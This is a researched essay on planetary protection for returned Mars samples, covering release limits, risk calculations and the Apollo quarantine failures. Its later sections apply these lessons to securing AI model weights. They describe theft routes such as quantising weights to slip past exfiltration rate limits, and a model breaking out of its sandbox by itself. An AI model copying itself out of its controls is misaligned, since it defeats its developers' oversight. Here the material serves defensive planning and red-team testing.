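The group kept the probability at one in a million, although it could find almost no justification for the number. It traced the figure to a 1973 notice in the US Federal Register, which treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". Regulators elsewhere copied the figure but applied it to different risks. American food regulation uses it for a person's lifetime risk of cancer, while British safety guidance uses it for the risk of dying in a given year.

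A limit for Mars samples cannot be based on one person's risk, because nobody knows what a release would do. So the group looked at fields that limit the probability of the event itself. Surgical instruments must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a live microbe after sterilisation, a level that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admits was "strictly arbitrary". Aviation has better grounds for its limit, but they depend on a historical record that Mars samples lack. European regulators started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and required new designs to do better.

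The latest review changed neither number. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, reports that ESA commissioned it after a safety panel found that the 2012 work needed updating. ESA's requirement now covers the first 100 years after launch from Mars. The reviewers called one in a million "a practical convention" and wanted research on whether recent pandemics have changed how much risk the public will accept. They also weakened an earlier assumption that microbes from extreme environments do not make people ill, because some could endanger people with weak immune systems. They thought Perseverance's samples were less risky than material from deeper underground, but saw no reason to relax the requirement. They want the whole framework re-examined at once if anyone confirms signs of life on Mars before the samples come back.

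American policy was less settled. For *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy*, Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2019) interviewed more than 50 people in the field and found disagreement about how cautious to be. One option they set out for the White House was to prohibit restricted returns until someone had established what risk was acceptable.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

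Checking a one-in-a-million limit by trial would take about three million faultless test missions, so engineers instead calculate the chance of a release with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways a failure could start and trace each one through the safeguards that might stop it. Then they assign a probability to each possible sequence of events and add up the probabilities of those that end in a release. Some of the figures behind this calculation come from component tests and past missions, and the rest come from expert judgement.

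NASA began using the method seriously after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. COSPAR lists a NASA presentation on the agency's approach among the papers for a planetary protection meeting in January 2026. COSPAR's policy suggests the method for outbound missions, along with assurance cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe.

In an invented example, a sample container's seal fails once in 10,000 missions, and a leak sensor misses one in 200 of those failures. Undetected seal failures then contribute 10⁻⁴ × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, to the chance of escape. If punctures by tiny meteoroids and damage on landing add another 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit. Engineers can see from this that the seal accounts for more than half of the risk, and work on it first.

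The sum is correct only if the seal and the sensor fail independently. If one hard knock can break both, the probability of escape by the first path alone could be as high as 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit.

### From release to harm

A release does no harm by itself. Several other things must also be true, and their probabilities multiply:

P(harm) = P(present) × P(viable) × P(released) × P(established) × P(harmful)

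Each term is the probability of an event, given that the earlier events have happened. The table shows the product for two sets of inputs. These are made up for illustration, except for the one-in-a-million limit for release, which both columns use.

| Term | Sceptical inputs | Cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The sample contains a Martian organism | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| The organism is alive | 10⁻² | 0.5 |
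| It gets out | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| It establishes itself on Earth | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ |
| It does serious harm | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Product | 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Release is the smallest term in both columns, so containment does more than anything else to keep the product low. But the two answers differ by a factor of 50 million, none of which comes from the release term. The largest part, a factor of 1,000, comes from the first line, which nobody can estimate. The European Science Foundation group said that scientists do not know whether Mars has life, how likely a sample is to contain it, or how it would interact with life on Earth. Experts share the belief that the risk is low, but they have not measured its frequency.

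The last two terms are no easier to estimate, though people can model them for a known disease. A risk assessment for a laboratory in Boston simulated a worker who carried the SARS virus out undetected, and in 8.8% of the runs at least 100 members of the public caught it. The simulation required information on how the virus spreads and how long it incubates, which nobody could supply for a Martian microbe.

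That leaves the chance of release as the only term engineers can calculate, and the calculation is weakest for the most likely causes. Judging by past escapes of dangerous microbes, the group thought these would be human error or a deliberate act once the material was in the laboratory, but it had not been asked to study human factors. If the true chance of release were one in 1,000, the cautious product would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

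For these reasons the group refused to call one in a million an acceptable risk. It called the number a reduction factor, which makes an unknown risk a million times smaller. Its example was the Ulysses solar probe, launched in 1990 with plutonium on board. Reviewers calculated that a release of the fuel would add at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The chance of an accident causing such a release was less than one in 100,000, which brought the added risk down to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The same calculation can't be done for Mars samples, because no one knows how much risk a release would add.

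### Guesses presented as engineering

Critics have long said that such calculations make guesses look like engineering. The objection is strongest against long chains of probabilities. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) examined a method derived from Sagan and Coleman's that starts with the number of microbes on a spacecraft and multiplies it by a series of reduction factors. The committee rejected the method for icy moons because many of the factors depend on one another. The report adds that the product is even more uncertain than its least certain factor.

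The Mars table has the same defect. A microbe tough enough to survive the journey is also more likely than average to survive on Earth, so estimating each line separately will probably give an answer that is too low.

NASA had asked the committee for better estimates of the factors. The committee found "no scientifically or logically defensible path" to them, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NRC Recommends New Method of Determining Planetary Protection Threat to Icy Bodies*. It proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead. COSPAR still asks teams planning missions to icy worlds to calculate a probability from such factors.

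Such guesses can be far off, as they were for the space shuttle. Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Defenders of numerical limits reply that a number usefully constrains design even if nobody can justify its exact value. The 1999 limit was partly meant to do this. NASA wanted a figure that the public and governments already accepted and that was strict enough to expose design problems and costs early. An engineer told only to make a system "as safe as possible" has no way to choose between two seals or to know when to stop adding weight. Sagan and colleagues also argued that when the stakes are very high, a small compound risk should not be treated as zero, and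 that whoever wants to relax the standard bears the burden of proof.

*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards* (1965) takes a position between the two camps. It objects mainly that COSPAR adopted a number without regard to how anyone would implement it. It proposes assuming the worst and calculating a baking time. In the worst case, a 2,000-pound lander would consist entirely of garden soil and contain about 2 × 10¹² spores. Reducing that to an expected 0.002 spores takes 15 tenfold cuts, so engineers would bake the lander for 15 times as long as one tenfold cut takes. The inputs are still rough, but the method gives technicians a baking time they can apply.

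That seems the right test of a numerical limit. One in a million is a useful target for a container because engineers can test seals and trace failures. It is not an estimate of the danger to Earth, and the people who set it never presented it as one.

### Tolerances for AI models

AI rules tend to give a number for the size of the harm and describe its likelihood only in words. California's 2025 act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 counts thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. ESA's rule gives a number for the chance of release but does not address the size of the harm.

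Other documents leave both to judgement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers set their own criteria for whether a risk is acceptable, and numerical estimates are optional in those criteria.

Standards for protecting model weights from theft usually specify which attackers must be stopped. A 2024 RAND report on protecting weights describes five security levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its more dangerous models to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. Neither RAND's levels nor Anthropic's requirement can be converted into a probability of theft.

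The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. This limit applies to the product of the whole chain above, including the terms that nobody can estimate, whereas the Mars limit applies only to release. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system, as Arthur Compton did for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Somebody would still have to decide what chance was low enough.

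Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung were more cautious in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They advised companies to define risk thresholds, such as a limit on how far a model may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage, and to use them to decide which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. For day-to-day decisions they preferred to rely on the abilities themselves, because risk estimates were not yet reliable enough. This resembles using one in a million as a design target, except that a Mars engineer can calculate whether a container meets the target.

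### Why the particle calculation does not transfer

People are the most likely cause of a leak, whether of particles from a laboratory or of an AI model, though particles can also escape through physical faults. But high-containment laboratories have decades of records, and the European Science Foundation group thought that these, or engineering data, could support a rough estimate of the chance of release. AI developers have little comparable history to draw on.

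Thieves also adapt, whereas a seal that fails once in 10,000 times does so whether or not anyone wants the contents. A thief looks for the weakest safeguard and, if the company repairs it, looks for the next weakest. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards therefore underestimates the chance of escape, because a competent thief will pick a route that avoids most of them. Staff can increase that chance by granting access to save time or by taking a copy themselves.

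Another problem is that a model's own actions link the terms for "present" and "released". A microbe inside a Martian particle does not make the particle more likely to get through a filter, but a model's skill at breaking into computers is both a hazard and a possible means of escape. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 has this skill, and the chance of escape is one in 100 for those checkpoints and one in a million for the others. The average chance of escape is then about 10⁻⁴, and multiplying that by the one-in-100 chance that a checkpoint has the skill gives 10⁻⁶. The true chance that a checkpoint both has the skill and escapes is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

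A speck of Martian dust would probably be lifeless, and wind and water would dilute whatever it carried, whereas a stolen file is an exact, working copy that the thief can copy again. The probability that what escapes is viable is therefore close to one for a checkpoint. File size offers some protection, because the whole file is large and a fragment of the weights is useless for most purposes.

A developer would also have to decide what the limit applies to. ESA's limit covers one mission for a century. An AI company makes new checkpoints all the time, so a limit of one in a million for each of 1,000 checkpoints would add up to a one in 1,000 chance that at least one escapes, if they were stored separately. But many share the same storage, and an intruder could take them all in one break-in. A limit per storage system per year would make more sense.

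Even then, a numerical limit would suit only some of the risks. Developers can count how often staff set the wrong permissions or put a file on the wrong server, and set a target for reducing those errors. For deliberate theft, a requirement to resist a named class of attacker is more useful than a limit of one in a million, because a company can hire people with similar skills and see whether they get in.

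## Building containment and proving that it works

The engineers who built the first laboratory for returned samples had to be ready for the Moon landing that President Kennedy had promised before the end of the decade, but they did not have to meet a one-in-a-million limit. They started late, because nobody at NASA raised the need for a special laboratory until February 1964, five years and five months before Apollo 11 returned.

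### From a clean room to a quarantine station

The first proposal was for a single room, ten feet by ten and seven feet high, where staff would open the sample boxes in a vacuum. The room was meant to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth. By May, as Carter recounts, the plan had grown to 8,000 square feet and about $11 million, but it still included no quarantine.

After the July 1964 conference, the building also had to protect Earth from the rocks, and its estimated cost at one point passed $23 million. In October 1965 NASA settled on an 86,000-square-foot design that would cost $9.1 million, plus $7 million for equipment. A House subcommittee turned the request down the following February, according to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), and NASA had to survey existing laboratories again to show that none was suitable.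 George Mueller, who ran the agency's manned flights, told Congress that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was one in 100 million. Later that year he lowered the estimate to one in a billion. He attributed both figures to biologists.

Congress granted $8.1 million in August 1966. To stay within that sum, the project's managers reduced the floor area, put the crew quarters and laboratories in one building, and installed one vacuum system instead of the planned two. Builders had already started on borrowed money. According to Carter, they finished in late September 1967, though the National Research Council dates the opening to 29 June.

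The laboratory's two purposes required opposite kinds of ventilation. Geologists and chemists wanted the pressure inside kept above the pressure outside, so that air would leak outwards and keep Earth's dirt off the samples. Biologists wanted it lower, so that air would leak inwards and nothing would drift out over Houston. The biologists won, which infuriated the geologists.

Staff were to open the boxes of lunar samples in a vacuum chamber called the F-201, working through gloves sealed into its wall. A vacuum was chosen because some scientists hoped to analyse gases only loosely bound to the rock, and nobody knew how lunar minerals would react with air. With room air outside the chamber, each glove had to withstand a pressure difference of about 100,000 pascals, or one atmosphere, compared with about 250 pascals for a glove in an ordinary biological safety cabinet.

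### The rehearsals of 1968 and 1969

NASA had a sensible plan for testing the building. In June 1967 Mueller asked for partial trials by the end of the year and a full dress rehearsal, from splashdown to the end of quarantine, by mid-1968. Staff were to treat every sample and test animal as they would on a real mission. Compton's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (1989) adds that Houston estimated it would need 11 months to prepare. The first simulation did not happen until late October 1968, and the F-201 was still not working. Gloves failed in ways that would have broken containment on a real mission.

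Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston centre, sent an inspection team led by John Hodge. In December the team listed 140 deficiencies to correct before a landing, and Hodge called the laboratory's management "generally sloppy". Its manager, the physicist Persa Bell, considered quarantine a waste of time and was barely on speaking terms with the doctor in charge of it. Bell had also approved so many improvements that workers tore up nearly finished laboratories to fit newer equipment. Gilruth set up a board to stop optional changes and gave Bell's administrative duties to a deputy.

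Later trials went no better. In February 1969 a filter leaked a mock contaminant into the car park. During the full rehearsal, from 3 to 29 March, every laboratory had a break in containment. The F-201 broke down repeatedly, its pumps contaminated the chamber with organic matter, and all the mice died. On 7 April David Sencer, who chaired the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, told NASA that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes, and listed 22 actions.

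NASA brought in experienced mission planners and held another simulation in June. According to the National Research Council, technical staff thought it went as badly as the one in March, but the acting director, a senior manager standing in for the occasion, declared it a success and certified the laboratory. The committee's inspectors had visited in late May, and nobody went back to check that NASA had made the changes they asked for. Instead, the person in charge of each test area signed a certificate of readiness, the last one less than 24 hours before splashdown. According to Degroot, quoted in IFLScience, tests had been finding critical faults for almost a year in the autoclaves, the steam chambers that sterilise equipment and waste. The autoclaves were still not ready when the astronauts and samples arrived.

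The rehearsals found the faults, some of them nine months in advance. But NASA had left too little time to correct them, and no outsider checked the repairs.

### Plague or Q fever

The committee had designed its safeguards around the deadliest microbe it could find, the plague bacterium *Yersinia pestis*. Hodge suggested testing the finished building with a live culture of another bacterium, *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever.

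*Coxiella* is a better test of whether a building leaks than the plague bacterium, although plague kills far more of its victims. The plague bacterium usually travels by flea, copes badly with harsh conditions and does not form spores, the dormant cells in which some bacteria survive heat and drought. *Coxiella* is tiny, drifts on the air and has a hardy, spore-like form. Fewer than ten cells can infect a person, though most patients recover. Hardiness matters because any microbe living near the surface of the Moon would have needed it. A barrier that held *Coxiella* would very probably hold plague too, but one that held plague might let something smaller and tougher through.

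Houston's managers objected strongly, and the committee itself advised against using "high hazard agents". A leak during the test might have made thousands of people in Houston ill, including some of the people due to run the mission. That is a good reason not to use Q fever, but it does not undermine Hodge's reasoning, because a harmless spore of similar size and toughness would test the same barrier. The February trial had already found a leaking filter by using a mock contaminant.

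A barrier needs testing against whatever escapes most easily, because whether an organism leaks depends on how small, mobile and durable it is. Its deadliness determines how much harm a leak would do.

### Lead time and simplicity

In 2002 the National Research Council drew lessons from Apollo for a future Mars laboratory. For Apollo, it counted two years of planning, which included quarantine only in the second year, then one year of construction and two years to hire and train staff. It found widespread agreement that this was too little time.

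The council also wanted the next laboratory to be as simple as possible. Many of the worst problems in Houston came from the F-201 and its gloves, and the vacuum had no particular benefit for the rocks. For Mars samples, the council recommended working in dry nitrogen or another inert gas rather than at Martian temperature and pressure. It thought cold storage would be easy enough, but that working on the samples in the cold would greatly complicate the design.

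Later planners allowed more time. The National Academies' *Sample-Receiving Facility and Program Oversight* allows 7 to 10 years before the laboratory opens for design, site selection, environmental review, construction and trials. It allows five or six years for developing techniques to contain and test samples. In 2008, an international working group estimated that the whole process would take about 12 years. Some of that time is for public consultation and possible lawsuits, neither of which delayed the Houston laboratory.

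### Sealing the samples at Mars

Apollo's containment was weakest between the Moon and Houston. No American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to lift the occupied capsule in high seas, so the astronauts had to open the hatch in the ocean. A filter for the air the capsule vented during descent would have weighed 30 pounds, which NASA considered too heavy. A robotic mission has no crew to keep alive, so engineers can seal everything before it leaves Mars.

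Perseverance's sample tubes already seal very well. *Helium Leak Rate Measurements of Flight-like Mars 2020 Sample Tubes* reports laboratory leak rates 1,000 to a million times below an earlier detection limit of 10⁻¹⁰ cubic centimetres per second. Even at the fastest of those rates, a cubic centimetre of helium would take about 300,000 years to escape.

A good seal does not contain the dust on the outside of the tube, however. Under the American and European plan, the spacecraft that caught the tubes' container in Mars orbit would enclose it in clean outer layers that had never been exposed to Mars. Conditions in space may help decontaminate the spacecraft itself. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* reports that a few Martian days in low orbit can inactivate microbes on outer surfaces and dust particles.

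The planned landing capsule had no parachute. Engineers designed it to survive hitting the Utah desert at full speed, which removed parachute failure as a risk. NASA's Genesis capsule, carrying solar wind particles, broke open in the same desert in 2004 when its parachutes did not deploy.

Much of this hardware had not been built when the programme closed. SpaceNews reported that reviewers in 2023 found the orbiting container lacked a "well-defined" design, which was delaying work on other parts of the mission.

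### A laboratory both clean and contained

The old dispute about air pressure matters even more for Mars, because a little contamination from Earth could ruin the search for life. *Mars Sample Receiving Facility Research and Development to Enable Preservation, Safe Containment* (Calaway, Mattingly and colleagues, 2022) lists the standards that Perseverance's builders had to meet, which are stricter than the cleanliness that Ebola laboratories are designed for. Each sample had to contain less than ten parts per billion of organic carbon from Earth, and the chance that it held a single microbe from Earth, dead or alive, had to be below one in 6,667.

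One proposed solution is a glovebox with two walls. The air in the surrounding room is kept 250 pascals below outdoor pressure, and the nitrogen inside the box, where the samples are, is kept 500 pascals below it. The gap between the walls holds very pure nitrogen at more than 35,000 pascals above outdoor pressure. If the inner wall leaks, clean nitrogen flows into the box, and if the outer wall leaks, it flows into the room, so nothing can pass between the samples and the room while the gap keeps its pressure. A drop in that pressure would warn the staff. The European Space Agency has paid for an early working model.

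The building around the glovebox is a separate problem. Harrington (2023), in *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Sample Receiving Facility (SRF) Assessment Study*, compares four ways to provide it:

| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a retired level 4 laboratory | Experienced staff and an accepting community | Hard to make clean enough |
| Construct a conventional new building | Fits the mission's needs | Slowest, and possibly the most expensive |
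| Assemble prefabricated modules | Cheaper, faster and easier to extend | Nobody has built a level 4 laboratory this way |
| Combine new and existing parts | Shares the advantages of both | Several construction projects at once |

NASA was aiming for a working laboratory by October 2033 until the programme closed. *Mars sample return campaign* gives the mass of each Perseverance sample as roughly 10 to 25 grams, so the building would have been large for its contents. *Planning Considerations for a Mars Sample Receiving Facility* describes an earlier exercise in which three design teams, each led by an architectural firm, worked independently on such a laboratory. Their designs shared many elements but differed significantly in how people would interact with the equipment.

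Preparing clean rooms can take years even when the samples need no biological containment, as with the asteroid samples that reached NASA in 2023. NASA's Houston staff began the research for new clean rooms in 2011 and finished building them in 2021. Calaway and colleagues describe a plan to let the new materials in the rooms give off their vapours for another two years before the samples arrived.

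China has about five years left to prepare its Hefei laboratory for the Tianwen-3 samples, roughly as long as Houston had for Apollo. The mission's chief scientist, Hou Zengqian, counts planetary protection among its main challenges, according to Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026). The laboratory is part of the first phase of a new science district. Xinhua describes its protection as "two-way", so it faces the same conflict between keeping samples clean and keeping them contained. China can draw on decades of experience with high containment and has no astronauts to house, but by the American estimates its schedule is still two to five years short, unless the work is further along than public announcements suggest.

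### A quarantine laboratory on the Moon

In a May 2026 paper in the journal *Ambio*, Frederick Moxley, a biodefence consultant and former Pentagon adviser, and Anthony Ricciardi, a biologist at McGill University, propose a laboratory on the Moon to quarantine samples before they reach Earth. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes fully automated units, a step above today's strictest biosafety level. Material could move on only after operators had confirmed that it was sterile.

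The argument comes from Ricciardi's work on invasive species, which can spread uncontrollably outside the places where they evolved. Cowing's *Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination* (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract, which cites many microbes that have adapted rapidly to extreme conditions. Ricciardi also worries about "rebound contamination", in which a microbe from Earth reaches Mars, mutates there and returns. David's *Scientists call for a secure lunar quarantine facility for extraterrestrial samples* (2026) gives the pair's example of a bacterium on the International Space Station that has become genetically distinct from its relatives on Earth.

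According to McGill University's account of their paper, Moxley and Ricciardi argue that no existing laboratory on Earth can guarantee containment of an unknown organism after an accident. They therefore want the laboratory to be on the Moon, 384,000 kilometres from the biosphere. They call the cost "negligible" compared with the possible ecological damage, as quoted in 404 Media's *We Need to Quarantine Aliens on the Moon, Scientists Propose* (2026).

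The idea has a precedent in a 1981 design study for NASA, which Cowing also describes. The study proposed an orbiting quarantine station of five modules, which the Space Shuttle would carry up one at a time, but NASA never built it.

The popular science site Hayadan notes that the new proposal has no engineering design, budget or schedule. Sending samples from Mars to the Moon would also be more complicated than sending them directly to Earth, and a malfunction might leave a sample that nobody could open, test or safely destroy. Harrington lists about 25 kinds of instrument for a Mars laboratory. Somebody would have to keep the lunar versions working by remote control, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep things simple.

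The argument about cost would justify too much, because almost any price looks negligible beside a large enough disaster. The same reasoning would support leaving the samples on Mars, which costs nothing. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much a lunar laboratory would reduce the chance of a release on Earth, after accounting for the risk added by extra handling and transport.

The plan also conflicts with COSPAR's grouping of the Moon with Earth. After a leak on the Moon, free travel between the two would have to end, or someone might bring the contamination to Earth. Distance would still help with the most likely cause of an escape, a mistake by laboratory staff, because no staff would be on site to become infected.

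### What containment means for a file

A training run produces its first checkpoints early, so the barrier around them has to be in place before training starts. Published frameworks broadly agree on what that barrier should include. The European Union's code of practice explicitly covers unreleased models. Under the code, developers should keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, give access to as few people as possible and guard against theft by insiders. The code also mentions sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. RAND's report on protecting weights recommends gathering all copies onto a few closely monitored systems. Under Anthropic's 2025 safeguards, a second person must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software.

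None of these measures is enough by itself. Encryption protects the weights on a disk, but they must be decrypted to run the model. Special hardware can shield them while they are in use, though that protection is newer and harder to apply across a whole cluster. Access logs help investigators after a theft, but they can help stop one only if someone is monitoring them at the time.

Another control, which Anthropic uses, is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This slows theft because the files are so large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but would need 185 days at one megabit per second, which gives a security team plenty of time to notice.

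A thief can round each weight from 16 bits to four, which makes the model slightly worse but cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the theft from 185 days to 46. A smaller model trained to imitate the original would be even quicker to steal. Testing the limit only with the full-sized file would miss these faster thefts, just as testing containment only against plague would miss the harder case of Q fever. The test should use the smallest copy still worth stealing and a route that attracts little attention, such as a routine backup.

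Complete isolation from outside networks is a much bigger step. RAND listed isolated networks among the measures needed against the most capable states, and expected them to take years to develop. They would also be inconvenient, because researchers want to run a new checkpoint at once, compare it with others and connect it to their usual tools. Geologists in 1969 similarly wanted to study the Moon rocks without waiting for the biologists' tests.

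### Rehearsing with a dummy checkpoint

A developer can test its defenses against theft without facing the dilemma that stopped the Q fever test. It can put a file of random numbers, the same size as the real weights, on the working system, with the same permissions and storage that the real checkpoint will have, and hire attackers to try to steal it. The file is as easy to steal as the real weights but worthless to whoever gets it.

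There is no equally good dummy for testing whether a model could break out by itself. Staff can use an earlier model that they have already evaluated, but it will usually be less capable than the new one. If the earlier model fails to get out, that is only weak evidence that the new one would fail too, for the same reason that containing plague is weak evidence that a facility can contain *Coxiella*.

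Little is public about whether developers run such trials before a training run ends. The European code calls for independent security reviews and staged attacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at its highest capability level, "Critical". For the level below, it requires them before release.

Anthropic put its stricter security standard into force in May 2025, on the day it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the standard, but could not rule it out. This resembles COSPAR's rule of treating "uncertain" as "no", but it came at a later stage, when the weights had already existed long enough for staff to test them. The announcement does not show how well the weights were protected before then. None of these documents describes a rehearsal like the one in March 1969. An equivalent would have staff follow a dummy checkpoint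 from its first save to the end of testing. Companies may well hold such exercises privately.

### Years for a laboratory, weeks between models

Anthropic first outlined its stricter standard in September 2023, in a policy that called the security part "containment measures". The company took 20 months to put the standard into force, and released Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 in the meantime. In late 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 29 days apart. No company can design new containment for each model at that pace. Containment has to be built in advance, for models a few years away whose abilities its builders can only forecast.

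Software is quicker to change than a building. Staff can withdraw a permission in a minute and fix some faults in a day. Isolated networks and special chips take far longer, and developers often have to settle the layout of a data centre before they know which models they will train in it.

Easy alteration also makes test results go out of date. Each new tool, permission or connection changes the barrier that was tested, much as Bell's improvements kept changing the Houston laboratory until Gilruth's board stopped them. A developer that held a successful rehearsal in March and has changed its systems every week since cannot rely on the result in July. It needs either a similar board or frequent repeat tests, at least of the parts that have changed.

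A large training run gives a developer time to test its containment, and the early checkpoints are usually much less capable than the later ones. The developer could try to steal a dummy file from its own systems in the first week, fix the weaknesses this revealed, and repeat the test before the run ends. If the second theft also succeeded, the developer could delay the evaluations or pause the run, whereas NASA received its last certificate when the astronauts were already on their way home.

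## Holding the object before it is cleared, and how containment failed

Apollo 11's astronauts, rocks and spacecraft all had to spend at least 21 days in quarantine. For the two men who walked on the Moon, the count began when they closed the hatch before leaving the surface. They reached the laboratory in Houston nearly a week later, and the most serious leaks happened during that time.

### A capsule that could not stay shut

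NASA first planned to keep the capsule closed until it was aboard an aircraft carrier. A crane would lift the capsule out of the Pacific with the crew inside, and the men would walk through a sealed tunnel into a converted Airstream trailer. If the barrier failed, the carrier would stay at sea indefinitely. If the aircraft taking the trailer to Houston crashed, NASA would quarantine the crash site.

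The plan conflicted with the crew's need for air. After splashdown, a valve circulated air through the cabin and blew it out, and engineers feared that the men would suffocate in a sealed capsule. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination had suggested a filter for this valve in about 1966. Houston replied that an effective filter would choke the ventilation, and that swimmers could not safely attach one in a rough sea. In October 1968 the committee asked again, this time for a filter with its own fan.

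After reviewing a simulated recovery in March 1969, the committee concluded that the procedure would let contamination out. Its chairman, David Sencer, wrote to NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that a leak at sea would make the rest of the quarantine useless. The committee considered asking NASA to postpone the landing, but instead asked for a filter on later missions, and on the first one only if this caused no delay. The regulator therefore agreed to exempt the first mission if a filter would delay it, even though that mission would return before anyone had tested any lunar dust.

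In May, Houston proposed ways to the committee to keep dust out of the capsule. The astronauts would vacuum their suits in the lunar module, take them off and seal them in bags. As they moved to the capsule, oxygen flowing the other way would carry loose dust away. During the 63-hour trip home, the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air would also trap particles. That would leave the astronauts as the only likely carriers, and they would put on sealed "biological isolation garments" before getting out.

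The committee accepted this for the first mission, subject to more tests, but later dropped part of it because the Apollo 10 crew warned that men undressing in the cramped lunar module could easily hit a window.

### From the lunar surface to Houston

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin brought dust into the lunar module on their suits. It irritated their skin and spread so widely that both men slept in their helmets and gloves. They had smelled it as soon as they first took their helmets off, so they had breathed it in. Vacuuming and filtering could reduce the dust in the capsule after that, but the crew had already been exposed.

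On 24 July the capsule vented air into the atmosphere on its way down. Once it was floating, a diver opened the hatch and threw in the isolation garments, which the astronauts put on before climbing out into a raft. They later found seawater inside the garments, so the seals had probably leaked. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer quoted by IFLScience, thinks that if the Moon had harboured anything able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

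The crew entered the trailer aboard the carrier, and President Nixon greeted them from outside. His party was ready to evacuate if the astronauts fell ill, although anyone who left after the first symptoms might have carried the infection with them. According to NASA's *August 5, 1969*, the rocks reached Houston the day after splashdown, the astronauts two days after that, and the capsule at the end of the month.

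Each stage of the journey added another chance of a leak. If the stages fail independently, the overall chance that something escapes is

P = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where each e is the chance of an escape at one stage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an organism in the dust had a 90% chance of escaping at sea and a 50% chance of escaping from the laboratory. The total is 95%, and a perfect laboratory would lower it only to 90%.

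The laboratory still mattered for the rocks because they travelled in sealed boxes. An organism that lived only inside rock or below the surface dust would have had its first real chance to escape in Houston.

### The breaches in the laboratory

Terry Slezak, a NASA photographic technician, was unpacking film on 25 July when he noticed that his hand was covered in black lunar dust. One of the astronauts had dropped the film magazine on the Moon (Aldrin according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, Armstrong according to *How a NASA Photographer Accidentally Touched Moon Dust 50 Years Ago*). Aldrin had left a handwritten note about the dust, but Slezak saw the note too late. He and the five men with him washed in bleach, showered and stayed in quarantine.

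More breaches followed over the next two weeks:

| Date in 1969 | What happened | People affected, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Slezak touched the dusty film magazine | 6 |
| 27 July | A bag of lunar samples leaked, and a drain overflowed in the room prepared for the capsule | |
| 28 July | A glove tore in a cabinet that held quail | |
| 29 July | Gas bubbled out of a bathroom fixture in the sample laboratory | |
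| 30 July | Gas in the drains made urinals and drinking fountains froth | |
| 1 August | A glove burst in the vacuum system | 2 |
| 2 August | An instrument punctured another cabinet glove | |
| 3 August | The vacuum chamber suddenly lost its pressure difference | |
| 5 August | Sewer lines bubbled in a men's lavatory | 3, kept under daily observation |
| 5 August | An autoclave leak sprayed staff with contaminated liquid | 4 |

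The dates for the burst glove and the autoclave come from *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. The historian Dagomar Degroot puts the glove a day earlier and the autoclave a day later. The building relied on low pressure inside to make air leak inwards, so even the faults that look trivial could matter. Gas coming back up through the drains suggests that air was moving by a route the designers had not intended.

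Counts of the people exposed differ widely. NASA mentions only Slezak's accident, which it calls the "only incident of note" in unpacking the returned items. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* lists three exposures involving seven people: Slezak, the two technicians with the burst glove and the four at the autoclave. Adding the five men who were with Slezak makes 12. DT Next's *Cosmic luck* (2023) reports Degroot's total as 24 workers.

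After the autoclave leak, 19 people were in quarantine, including the three astronauts and the support staff who had gone in with them as planned. That leaves at most 16 others, so Degroot's 24 probably covers more than those two weeks. During Apollo 12, a torn glove sent 11 geologists into quarantine. Adding them to the 12 gives 23, which is close to Degroot's 24, though the match may be a coincidence.

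### Why the quarantine failed

NASA put the astronauts' lives first, so some of its rules defeated the purpose of the quarantine. Carl Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that a medical emergency would end an astronaut's isolation. The quarantine was meant to contain lunar infections, but an astronaut who became gravely ill with one would have gone to an ordinary hospital.

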